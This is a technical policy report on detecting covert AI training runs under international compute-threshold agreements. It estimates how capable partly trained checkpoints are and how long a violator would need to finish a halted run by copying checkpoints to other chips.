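# Catching a covert AI training run midway or after it has finished: what early detection is worth

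## Training runs, checkpoints and the moment of violation

Large AI models are made in training runs, in which thousands of specialized chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up the model. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid runs above a certain size. They reason that the largest runs tend to produce the most capable systems, and that nobody can yet tell before training which of those systems would be dangerous. A state or company bound by such an agreement could still try to train a large model in secret. In this report, that party is the violator, and the state or international body that checks compliance is the verifier.

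It seems clear that the verifier should want to discover a covert run while it is still going. The benefit of doing so is harder to estimate, because a model already has some capability halfway through training, and its owner can copy it to other machines and continue training there.

### The stages of a run

A language model is a neural network, a very long formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The chips run the network on a batch of text, and it predicts each next fragment of a word (a token). The chips then measure the error in the predictions and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it. They update all the weights accordingly and move on to the next batch. The size of each update depends on a setting called the learning rate. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*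 (Shavit, 2023), an early technical design for monitoring such runs, refers to thousands or millions of these updates in a single run.

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns from a huge and varied body of text. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a network with 500 billion weights that reads 33 trillion tokens needs roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

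Developers commonly end pretraining with a cool-down, a short phase in which they lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to near zero. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, and smaller ones let them settle, so the model improves quickly for little extra computing. The cool-down often takes up about the last tenth of pretraining, though practice varies, and some developers instead lower the rate gradually over the whole run.

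A freshly pretrained model continues text well but is hard to use for practical tasks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, partly by showing it good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Drafters of agreements have mostly targeted pretraining, because the size of the pretraining run is the easiest way to estimate a model's likely capability. Scher and Thiergart (2024) take that approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but add that governments may later need to coordinate on post-training or on how finished models are run.

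### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state at some point in training. Developers save them regularly because parts often fail in a cluster of many thousands of chips, and since the chips work in step, a single failure can stop the whole run. The team can then restart from a recent checkpoint and lose a few hours of training instead of two months. If the model's error shoots up and stays high, the team can also return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with different settings or data. Teams also test checkpoints to see whether the run is worth continuing.

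A checkpoint that contains only the weights is enough to use the model. Resuming training exactly where it stopped also requires the optimizer state. This is a set of extra numbers that the training procedure keeps for each weight, mainly running averages of recent adjustments.

Some verification schemes use checkpoints as evidence. In Shavit's design, the chips save snapshots of the weights at random times, and inspectors can compare these with the developer's record of the run, which includes intermediate checkpoints. For a violator, though, checkpoints mainly protect against losing work. If someone cuts the power to the data centre, the violator loses only the work since the last checkpoint, provided a copy of it survives somewhere out of reach.

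### What a compute threshold forbids

A compute threshold is a total number of FLOP above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires permission for it. Drafters would mostly prefer to limit what models can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, states this preference explicitly but limits compute instead, because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures that nobody has thought to test for, whereas a limit on compute lets governments step in before a dangerous capability exists.

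The proxy is imperfect, as its defenders admit. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year unless someone revises it.

There is no agreed compute threshold above which a training run should be banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four name a figure. One would ban training runs from 10²⁴ FLOP, another from 10²⁵, and the remaining two from 10²⁷, with a licence required from 10²⁵. EU law also uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but not as a ban. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the current text of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places extra duties on its provider. *Verification methods for international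 AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10²⁵ FLOP.

A cumulative threshold counts all the training a model has received, so a violator who pauses a covert run and resumes it in another building does not reset the count.

### Four moments, and when the violation begins

People often speak of "catching a training run" as if it were one event. Four separate moments are in play.

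The run starts when the chips begin to adjust the weights. It crosses the threshold when the total compute used passes the permitted amount. The planned end is when the developer has used all the compute it set aside. First use is when somebody puts the model to work, whether by selling access to it or by privately giving it to a few engineers. First use normally comes after the planned end, since post-training and testing take time, but a violator in a hurry can put a checkpoint to work while training continues.

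The wording of the agreement determines which of these counts as the moment of violation. If the agreement only sets a cap, a developer has done nothing wrong until the run crosses it. Shavit points out that a snapshot from before the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped right after it. His guarantees therefore cover only runs of at least twice the threshold, which continue past it long enough for a snapshot to be taken during clearly illegal training. He notes that a verifier who wants to catch violators sooner can set the monitoring threshold at a fraction of the real one.

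A duty to report moves the violation to the start of the run or earlier. Scher and colleagues propose that each party report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and wait for written approval from inspectors. Under a similar EU rule, described on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can apply well before a run ends because developers allocate compute in advance and so know how large the run will be, according to the Act's recital 112 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

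Some proposals would make an undeclared cluster a violation even before anyone trains a model on it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. The first breach may then be the delivery of chips to a secret cluster, months before a run starts. A violator can also hide a run inside a declared cluster by misreporting what the chips are doing, in which case the first breach is the run itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats secret clusters and hidden runs in declared clusters as separate problems for the verifier.

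### A reference case

In this hypothetical example, which uses round numbers, an agreement forbids training above 10²⁵ FLOP. A violator secretly plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit, on 20,000 H100 chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP is all pretraining, including the cool-down, and any post-training is additional.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second; Shavit uses that figure, and Scher and colleagues give 989 trillion, which is nearly the same. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so the case assumes that they achieve 40% of their peak. The daily total is then

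20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Dividing the threshold and the planned total by this rate gives the calendar of the run.

| Moment | Day | FLOP used so far | Multiple of the permitted compute | Share of the run still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Crossing of the threshold | about 15 | 10²⁵ | 1 | 90% |
| Half done | about 72 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 50% |
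| Planned end | about 145 | 10²⁶ | 10 | 0% |

The 40% is an assumption, and the dates depend on it. At 50%, which Scher and colleagues assume in their own cost estimate, the violator crosses the limit on about day 12 and finishes on about day 116. The number of chips affects the dates more. With 100,000 chips, the violator crosses the limit on day 3 and finishes the run in 29 days. With 5,000, it stays under the limit for 58 days and needs about 19 months to finish.

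Other thresholds would also change when the violation occurs. This cluster would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 35 hours, and their 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in about 21 minutes. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison caps a cluster's speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The reference cluster's peak speed is twice that, so under such a rule it would be illegal before day 0.

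A verifier who stopped the run in the table on day 72 would prevent half of it, but the violator would already have used five times the permitted compute. If the whole run is *k* times the limit, a violator caught after a fraction *f* of it has used *f* × *k* times the limit. A violator who plans to use twice the limit reaches it halfway through the run. One who plans to use a hundred times the limit reaches it after 1% of the run and has used fifty times the limit by the halfway point.

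### Detection time and response time

Two intervals determine when on this calendar the violator has to stop. The first, detection time, runs from the start of the violation to its discovery. In the reference case, the violation starts on day 0 because the violator hid the run and intended from the outset to exceed the limit. Under a bare cap, the violation would start only when the run crossed the limit, so every detection time would be about two weeks shorter. Discovery before the run's planned end counts as midway detection, and discovery after it counts as late detection.

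Response time runs from discovery until the violator can no longer continue the run. It includes the time the verifier needs to confirm the finding, win other governments' support and get the chips switched off. It also includes the time needed to deal with copies, because the violator could otherwise continue elsewhere from a saved checkpoint. A day's delay in responding gives the violator as much extra training time as a day's delay in detection. If the verifier discovers the run on day 72 and needs 30 days to act, and the chips keep working in the meantime, the violator reaches about seven times the permitted compute. If the verifier discovers the run on day 120 and again needs 30 days, the run finishes before the response does, and midway detection does not reduce the amount of training.

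### What an earlier discovery is for

The value of discovering the run on day 15, day 72 or day 145 depends on what discovery lets others prevent. In the literature on verifying AI agreements, Wasil and colleagues call for "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means that the verifier learns of the violation before the violating nation has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage. Read strictly, this standard is very demanding. On day 15 of the reference case the violator has used only as much compute as the agreement allows anyone to use, but from day 16 it is ahead of every party that kept to the limit. The definition doesn't specify whether a lead of a few days' training, or of two months, is "meaningful".

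Shavit aims to catch a run within a fixed period after its end, 30 days in his worked examples, so a discovery on day 175 of the reference case would still count as a success. That standard is reasonable if the purpose is to deter violators by making exposure nearly certain, but it is poorly suited to preventing the model from being created. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and explicitly leave out the response. Scher and colleagues do cover the response, in a draft that obliges a party that discovers a forbidden run to report it, and to halt it "if it is ongoing".

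These papers mostly examine whether a verifier can find a violation at all, and seldom estimate the value of finding it a month sooner. That value depends first on what the violator already has when the violation is discovered.

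## How capable a partly trained model is

By day 72 of the reference case, the violator's model has had half its planned training. Such a model would come close to the finished one on many tests but lag far behind on others. Its capability also depends heavily on whether the violator uses the checkpoint as it is or first puts a little more computing into it.

### Loss over the course of a run

Developers track a training run by its loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text. At each position in a text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. An untrained network that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.5.

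The loss then drops steeply, because the most common patterns appear in every batch. The network soon learns which words are frequent and how they combine into phrases, which improves a huge number of predictions. The remaining patterns are rarer: a particular chemical reaction, or a trick for finding software bugs, may appear once in many millions of tokens, and learning it improves only the few predictions that depend on it. Each further improvement therefore takes more text than the one before.

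Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to this pattern. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built with its help:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss at the end of a run, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens the network has trained on. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that no amount of training removes, since text is partly unpredictable. The term with N (A = 406.4, α = 0.34) is the loss added because the network is finite, and the term with D (B = 410.7, β = 0.28) is the loss added because the training text is finite. Their sum is the reducible loss.

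Suppose the violator's network has 9.1 × 10¹¹ weights and is trained on 1.83 × 10¹³ tokens. This takes 10²⁶ FLOP and gives about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. (A network half as large could use the same compute by training on twice as much text.) At the end of the run, the network term is about 0.035 and the text term about 0.079, so the reducible loss is 0.114. At the halfway point, the network term is the same, but the text term is 2^0.28, or 1.21, times as large. It is therefore 0.096, and the reducible loss is 0.131.

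The coefficients are open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recovered the original data points from the published charts and found that the 2022 coefficients fit them poorly. It estimated new ones: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table shows the reference case under both sets.

| Point in the run | Tokens read | Reducible loss, 2022 coefficients | Reducible loss, 2024 re-fit |
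|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (day 1 to 2) | 1.83 × 10¹¹ | 0.323 | 0.192 |
| 10% (about day 15) | 1.83 × 10¹² | 0.186 | 0.102 |
| 50% (about day 72) | 9.15 × 10¹² | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| 100% (about day 145) | 1.83 × 10¹³ | 0.114 | 0.063 |

The re-fit nearly halves the reducible loss but hardly changes how the halfway point compares with the end of the run. At the halfway point, the reducible loss is 15% above its final value with the old coefficients and 13% to 14% above it with the new ones. The second half of the run lowers total loss by less than 1%.

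Both versions extrapolate the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. The largest networks in that data had about 16 billion weights, and the violator's has more than fifty times as many. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on training an open model with 30 billion weights, warns that seemingly minor fitting choices shift the exponents, and that differences too small to matter at the scale of the fit become large at trillions of tokens. The third decimal place in the table is therefore unreliable, but the curve's overall shape, steep early and shallow late, is much more reliable.

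### Why loss is not capability

Halting the run on day 72 would prevent only a small further drop in loss, but it could still prevent a large gain in skills a government might fear. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most of that text has nothing to do with those skills, so a model can get much better at finding security flaws while its loss barely falls.

Small improvements in a model's reliability can also make a large difference on long tasks. If a job has fifty steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job in about 8% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in about 36% of attempts.

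In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred small models from scratch, varying one stage of training at a time. Two of the models had 4 billion weights each, one pretrained on 80 billion tokens and the other on 160 billion. Both then received the same additional mathematical text and the same fine-tuning, a short round of further training on worked examples. The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each maths problem and took the most common one. The model with less pretraining solved 13.2% of the problems and the other solved 26.4%. By the 2022 formula, doubling the pretraining text would lower the reducible loss by about 11%, slightly less than the second half of the reference run did. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different text, but a small change in loss accompanied a doubling of the maths score.

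*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report from two institutes in Zhongguancun on an open model with 7 billion weights, gives more detail on the order in which skills appear. The team tested 54 checkpoints, none of them fine-tuned, from the main part of pretraining, which covered 4.19 trillion tokens. Each score below is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints.

| Test | First checkpoints | Around 1.0 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion tokens | Last checkpoints | Share of the gain made by 2.5 trillion |
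|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 96% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 76% |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworked school maths problems) | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 76% |

At 2.5 trillion tokens the model was 60% of the way through, or about day 87 of the reference case. By then it had nearly all the exam knowledge it would get from this stage, but its programming was still improving noticeably. The GSM-Symbolic row is based on only 50 questions, so one more correct answer raises a checkpoint's score by two points.

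Larger models also learn the abilities closest to plain language first and technical ones later. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints of six models with between 7 and 67 billion weights. Scores on everyday common sense rose quickly during the first 300 billion tokens and then levelled off. Scores on science questions and on exams across many subjects rose later, in the middle of training.

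### What a raw checkpoint hides

Tests on a checkpoint taken straight from the middle of a training run tend to understate the capability available to its owner. One reason is that the learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than the Chinchilla formula predicts for the same number of tokens. The formula describes finished runs in which the learning rate had been lowered by the end.

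Qi and colleagues compared models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with a complete learning-rate schedule against checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. All the models then got the same brief fine-tuning. On general language tests, the 40-billion-token checkpoint scored almost as well as the dedicated model, at 49.06% against 49.38%. On the easiest problems in a set of competition mathematics, the dedicated model solved 18.0% in at least one of sixteen attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%. The checkpoints at 20 billion tokens also lagged, but by less. The researchers attribute the gap to the missing fall in the learning rate and to data that the longer run had not yet repeated. Scores this low are noisy, but the checkpoints were behind on every measure in the comparison.

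The owner of a checkpoint can close much of this gap with a cool-down. *MiniCPM* (Hu et al., 2024) found that a cool-down over the last 10% of the tokens gave the full benefit, while 2.5% was too short. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) found that a constant learning rate with a cool-down of less than 20% of the steps matched a well-tuned schedule that lowers the rate gradually throughout. Both papers studied small models.

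In the reference case, a violator who stops ordinary training on day 72 and spends a tenth of the shortened run on a cool-down needs another 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes eight days on the original cluster. The result is a properly finished model trained with a little over half the planned compute. Its loss should be close to the halfway figure in the table above.

A violator who expects to be discovered can prepare by keeping the learning rate constant. Almost any checkpoint is then a good place to begin a cool-down, whereas a gradually falling rate requires the developer to choose the length of the run in advance. Constant rates are already common. After a brief warm-up, the model in *No Second Run* was trained at one learning rate for 11.5 of its 11.8 trillion tokens. The Zhongguancun team also held the rate constant through the main part of pretraining.

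Testing without fine-tuning also understates a checkpoint's capability. *No Second Run* reports results for 23 checkpoints, each lightly fine-tuned on 6.3 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instructions. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the raw checkpoints stayed around 61 points on one set of tests and seemed to have stopped improving. After fine-tuning, the same checkpoints rose from 65.3 to 66.8 on a second set. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the raw scores were flat again, while the fine-tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned only once, so a difference of a few tenths between neighbours may be chance, but the rise over each whole stretch is less likely to be.

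The raw scores also ranked the checkpoints poorly. In the later group of ten, the correlation between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.44, where 1 means identical order. An inspector who seized two checkpoints and tested them without fine-tuning could easily misjudge which was more capable.

This fine-tuning took very little compute. One pass over its data amounts to about 0.05% of the tokens in pretraining, and the team never used more than two passes, or about 0.1%. If 0.1% were also enough for the violator's model, the work would take the reference cluster three and a half hours. Anyone estimating what a violator has on day 72 should assume a model that has been through cool-down and fine-tuning, because a party that could build the cluster could easily do both.

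### Skills that arrive late

The evidence so far mostly suggests that a model has much of its ability by the halfway point of training. The last stages complicate this, because developers save their best and most specialised data for the end.

After general pretraining on 4.19 trillion tokens, the Zhongguancun model was trained on another 600 billion tokens in a stage the team calls mid-training. This stage used more worked reasoning, instructions and records of models using software tools, at half the earlier learning rate. The team saved checkpoints along the way and briefly fine-tuned each on the same data. According to *ZGCM-1*, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.83% at the end of general pretraining to 74.12% at the end of mid-training. Scores also rose from 43.29% to 73.78% on HumanEval+, a programming test, and from 29.57% to 72.64% on a test of following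 precise instructions.

Mid-training made up only an eighth of all the tokens up to that point, so these are very large gains for the compute. The comparison isn't clean, because the last checkpoint had three passes over the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones had two. The authors describe the result as diagnostic evidence rather than a strictly matched comparison. An extra pass of fine-tuning seems unlikely to account for a doubling in maths. The lower learning rate probably contributed to the gains, and nobody separated its effect from that of the better data.

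The released model scored 97.1% on the same problems after full fine-tuning and with room to reason at length before answering. That test allowed far longer answers, so one can't simply add the increase to the others, but it does show how much better the finished model was than the model after general pretraining.

Qi and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of pretraining directly on maths problems, and it solved 6% of a set of school-level problems. When they first trained it on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, the same fine-tuning brought it to 21%. Without the extra training, reinforcement learning sometimes made the model worse than fine-tuning alone.

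Skill at long computer tasks may come later still. In the run that *No Second Run* describes, the training data included records of software agents at work (models that carry out programming jobs step by step) only in the last 200 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. After light fine-tuning, the finished model had the highest average score among the similarly sized models compared, across four tests that included repairing real software and a cybersecurity benchmark. A checkpoint from 6 trillion tokens might have done nearly as well if it had been trained on the same late data, but the published comparison covers only the finished model, and no one appears to have tried this.

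Late training may not make up for missing pretraining. In the comparison of 4-billion-weight networks by Qi and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised both scores, but the network with half the pretraining still reached only 20.0%, compared with 34.8% for the other. The researchers conclude that in their setting reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally. If so, halting pretraining also lowers what post-training can achieve.

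Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tested partly trained models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The task was to pick the correct next step in a proof without writing out any reasoning. Its difficulty is measured by "lookahead", the number of steps a solver has to search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Training began with easy proofs and moved on to harder ones whenever the model got 98% right. The researchers gave 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of this training to each of three checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia, from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

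Pythia's full pretraining ran for 143,000 steps. The checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 10,000 (about 0.7% and 7% of the run) both reached a lookahead of 27, and the one from step 100,000 (about 70%) reached 57. The fully pretrained model had reached 52 with the same amount of compute, in a separate experiment with slightly different settings. These are single runs, and the difference between 52 and 57 probably means little. But the last 30% of pretraining brought no visible benefit for this skill, while the stretch between 7% and 70% doubled what the model could learn. In the reference case, a halt on day 10 would have denied the violator a great deal and a halt on day 101 nothing. The experiment did not test a checkpoint near the halfway point.

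The compute that developers spend after pretraining has also grown. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reported that post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI said that it ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at the scale of pretraining. Fine-tuning for the open model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) used at most about 4% as many tokens as the earlier stages, not counting any reinforcement learning. Leading developers seldom publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training for their newest models, so post-training's share at the frontier in 2026 is uncertain.

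In the reference case, post-training with 10% of the pretraining compute would add two weeks. Post-training with as much compute as pretraining would add five months, and probably more, because reinforcement learning has to generate long answers token by token and uses the chips less efficiently. A verifier who discovered such a run on day 145, at the end of pretraining, would find that the violator still had much of the useful work to do.

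### From small open models to frontier runs

Almost all the evidence above comes from models far smaller than the one a violator would build. The models in *No Second Run* and *ZGCM-1* each took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 1/500 of the reference run, and neither would have broken any of the bans under discussion. The largest pretraining run in *EvoLM* used nearly 30 times less compute than either of those.

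Some skills never appear in a small network, so its checkpoints can't show when they would appear in a larger one. In the proof experiments by Huang and colleagues, the smallest Pythia, with 160 million weights, got stuck at a lookahead of 9 however long they trained it. The 2.8-billion-weight version reached 133 and was still improving. A skill that appears three-quarters of the way through a 10²⁶ FLOP run could therefore be missing from the record of open models.

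Small models are also trained on far more text for their size. The Zhongguancun model was trained on more than 550 tokens per weight in general pretraining, while the violator's network would be trained on 20. Qi and colleagues found that the benefits of more general text levelled off somewhere between 80 and 160 tokens per weight. When they increased the text from 80 to 160 billion tokens, their network with 1 billion weights gained almost nothing in maths, while the one with 4 billion weights doubled its score. The reference run would end well short of that plateau. The records of small open models, which show little improvement in the second half of training, therefore probably make a midway halt look less useful than it would be against a very large network. If the violator trained a smaller network on more text, the second half would matter less.

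The large late gains in small models may mislead in the opposite direction. Both 2026 teams used other models to write or repair part of their late training data. *No Second Run* took its agent records from existing DeepSeek and OpenAI models. A small developer can gain skills at low cost this way because stronger models exist to learn from. A violator trying to get ahead of everyone else has no stronger model to learn from for the skills that would put it ahead. It would have to develop them by trial and error in reinforcement learning, which costs much more.

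A partly trained model's capability depends on data and methods as well as scale. *No Second Run* describes a project in which the developers corrected errors in their data and training settings and started over twice. The final version scored 56.8 after 1 trillion tokens, slightly more than the previous version had reached after 3 trillion. Two violators who planned to use the same amount of compute, and were stopped after using the same share of it, could therefore hold models with quite different capabilities.

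### Two readings of a halt at the halfway point

On the more pessimistic reading, a verifier who stops the run on day 72 has prevented little. The reducible loss is already within about 15% of its final value, and the model has most of the knowledge that exams test. In *No Second Run*, the checkpoint at 6 trillion tokens averaged 66.0 after fine-tuning, about nine-tenths of the 72.9 measured at 11.5 trillion, though the earlier checkpoint had one more pass over the fine-tuning data. Such a model may be all the violator needs for a purpose such as producing propaganda, which mainly requires fluent language and general knowledge.

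The more hopeful reading is that, on the day of the halt, the violator would have a knowledgeable model that is not yet much use for the most worrying tasks. The skills that an agreement would be meant to prevent, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without supervision, depend on programming and on long chains of correct steps. Those abilities were still rising in late pretraining and made their largest jumps afterwards. This reading rests on a reasonable analogy with maths and programming tests, because no public experiment has tracked dangerous skills themselves across the checkpoints of a frontier run.

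Both readings can be true of the same checkpoint, but they differ on how long the violator would stay in that position, because skills that arrive late in training don't necessarily take much compute. Mid-training in *ZGCM-1* used about a seventh as much compute as the pretraining before it. At the same ratio, the holder of the day-72 checkpoint would need about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten days on the original cluster, to add equivalent mid-training. If frontier skills instead require reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, the violator would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, as much as it had used up to the halt. The first amount is modest enough to find elsewhere, but the second would take another large cluster.

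## Copying a checkpoint and finishing the run elsewhere

If inspectors switch off the main cluster on day 72, the violator still has its saved checkpoints, which are small enough to copy in an afternoon. How long the halt delays the violator depends mostly on how many chips it has left.

### The size of a checkpoint

A model with 10¹² weights would be slightly larger than the reference case, which has 9.1 × 10¹¹. Developers commonly store weights for everyday use as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, so this model's weights alone would fill 2 terabytes (TB).

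A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger than the weights alone. A single update changes most weights so little that rounding to 16 bits would erase the change, so the training software usually also keeps a 32-bit copy and applies the updates to that. Adam, the most common procedure for calculating the updates, adds an optimizer state with two averages per weight: the momentum, which tracks the recent direction of the adjustments, and the variance, which tracks their typical size. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025), a paper on training with rented chips, lists the weights, momentum and variance as parts of a saved training state.

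| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for 10¹² weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Momentum | 4 | 4 TB |
| Variance | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

This total is somewhat high, because some developers store the averages in fewer bits and the software can recreate the 16-bit weights from the 32-bit ones.

Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 16-bit weights take about 27 minutes to move and the full checkpoint about three hours. At 1 gigabit per second, they take four and a half hours and 31 hours. The full checkpoint, about 14 TB, would also fit on one of the largest commercial hard drives.

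The violator therefore needs only a few hours' warning to save 72 days of work by 20,000 chips. It may need no warning at all, because developers often already keep copies in separate storage. A verifier that has just closed a building should assume that a recent copy exists outside it, unless it has evidence otherwise.

### What the violator needs to resume

The training text takes up more space than the model. The reference run uses 1.83 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 73 TB at four bytes per token. The half still unused on day 72 would take eight hours to move at 10 gigabits per second. Much of this text probably comes from the public web, so a violator who lost it could gather and filter it again. The specialised data that developers save for the end of training would be harder to replace, especially if the violator had made it with its own earlier models.

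The code is tiny by comparison. The violator must copy it along with the run's settings, such as the learning rate and the place in the data where training stopped. A violator who lost the record of that place would train the model on some of the same text twice, which does little harm.

The new site also needs enough chips to hold the model. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, and the full training state of the violator's network is nearly 13 TB, so the site would need about 160 chips just to store it, and more to leave room for the calculations. Above that minimum, the number of chips mainly affects the speed of training.

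Losing the optimizer state sets a violator back less than the state's size suggests. With common settings, the momentum is an average over roughly the last ten updates, and the variance over the last twenty to a thousand. A violator who has only the weights can start with empty averages and a low learning rate, then raise the rate gradually as the averages fill up. If this takes 2,000 updates in a run of a million, the violator loses 0.2% of the run, or seven hours on the original cluster and three days on one a tenth the size. There appears to be no public measurement of this loss at 10²⁶ FLOP, but makers of open models usually release only the weights, and other developers regularly continue training them. A verifier who seized the full checkpoint but missed a copy of the weights would probably delay the run by only days.

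Moving a run to a different number of chips used to be harder. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers give each chip a few layers, or a slice of a layer, and run many copies of the arrangement on different batches of text. The saved files follow that arrangement. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) reports that the training software of the time was designed for a fixed set of chips and could not resume a run on a different set. It presents a method for converting the files to suit a new number of chips and a new way of dividing the model. In the paper's tests, the change did not reduce the model's quality.

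Such conversions are now routine. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) counted them on one company's platform, which trains models for text, images and video. In six months, developers rearranged checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pretraining, or about ten times a day. They did so another 13,080 times to move a model from one stage of training to the next, and 19,844 times to test a model.

The 2025 paper on rented chips covers a situation closer to a seizure. A spot instance is a cheap rented machine that the cloud provider can take back at short notice, so a team training on them must expect to lose chips during a run. The paper's system, AutoHet, saves each layer separately and redistributes the layers across whatever chips remain, even if they are of different types. The paper's simplest example moves a six-layer model from three chips to four. Moving the reference run from 20,000 chips to 2,000 would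 take more engineering, but a team able to start such a run should manage it.

### How long the rest of the run takes

Let *C* be the planned compute, *c* the compute used by the time of the halt, and *r* the compute per day that the violator still has. The time needed to finish is then

(*C* − *c*) / *r*.

Suppose the verifier seizes the main cluster, but the violator has 2,000 H100s elsewhere. If these also run at 40% of their peak, they perform about 6.9 × 10²² FLOP per day, a tenth of the original rate.

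| Day of the halt | FLOP still to come | Time to finish if a checkpoint survives | Time to finish if no copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 × 10²⁵ | about 1,300 days | about 1,450 days |
| 72 | 5 × 10²⁵ | about 720 days | about 1,450 days |
| 145 | 0 | 0 | about 1,450 days |

If a checkpoint survives, each day of earlier detection adds ten days to the time the violator needs to finish the run after the halt, because the seized cluster did ten times as much work per day as the remaining one. In general, if the seized cluster is *m* times as fast as the remaining one, each day of earlier detection adds *m* days.

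The completion date moves slightly less than this, because a violator halted a day earlier can also start on the smaller cluster a day earlier. A violator stopped on day 15 finishes around day 1,320, and one stopped on day 72 finishes around day 800. Halting the run 57 days earlier therefore delays completion by about 520 days, or about nine days for each day earlier.

If the verifier also destroys every copy, the violator has to start again and needs about 1,450 days no matter when the halt came. Destroying the copies adds about 150 days if the halt comes on day 15, and 720 days if it comes on day 72. A verifier confident of finding every copy has much less reason to hurry, at least if its only aim is to delay the finished model.

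The number of chips left to the violator can matter as much as the day of detection.

| H100s left to the violator | Time to finish after a halt on day 15 | Time to finish after a halt on day 72 | Days added by each day of earlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 130 days | 72 days | 1 |
| 10,000 | 260 days | 145 days | 2 |
| 5,000 | 520 days | 290 days | 4 |
| 2,000 | 1,300 days | 720 days | 10 |
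| 500 | 14 years | 8 years | 40 |
| 0 | never | never | not applicable |

A violator with a second cluster as large as the first loses only the time it takes to move. If the verifier leaves the violator 2,000 chips, a halt on day 72 delays it longer than a halt on day 15 would if it had 5,000. If the violator has no chips left, a halt on either day 15 or day 144 prevents completion until it gets more, although a model stopped on day 144 is already practically finished.

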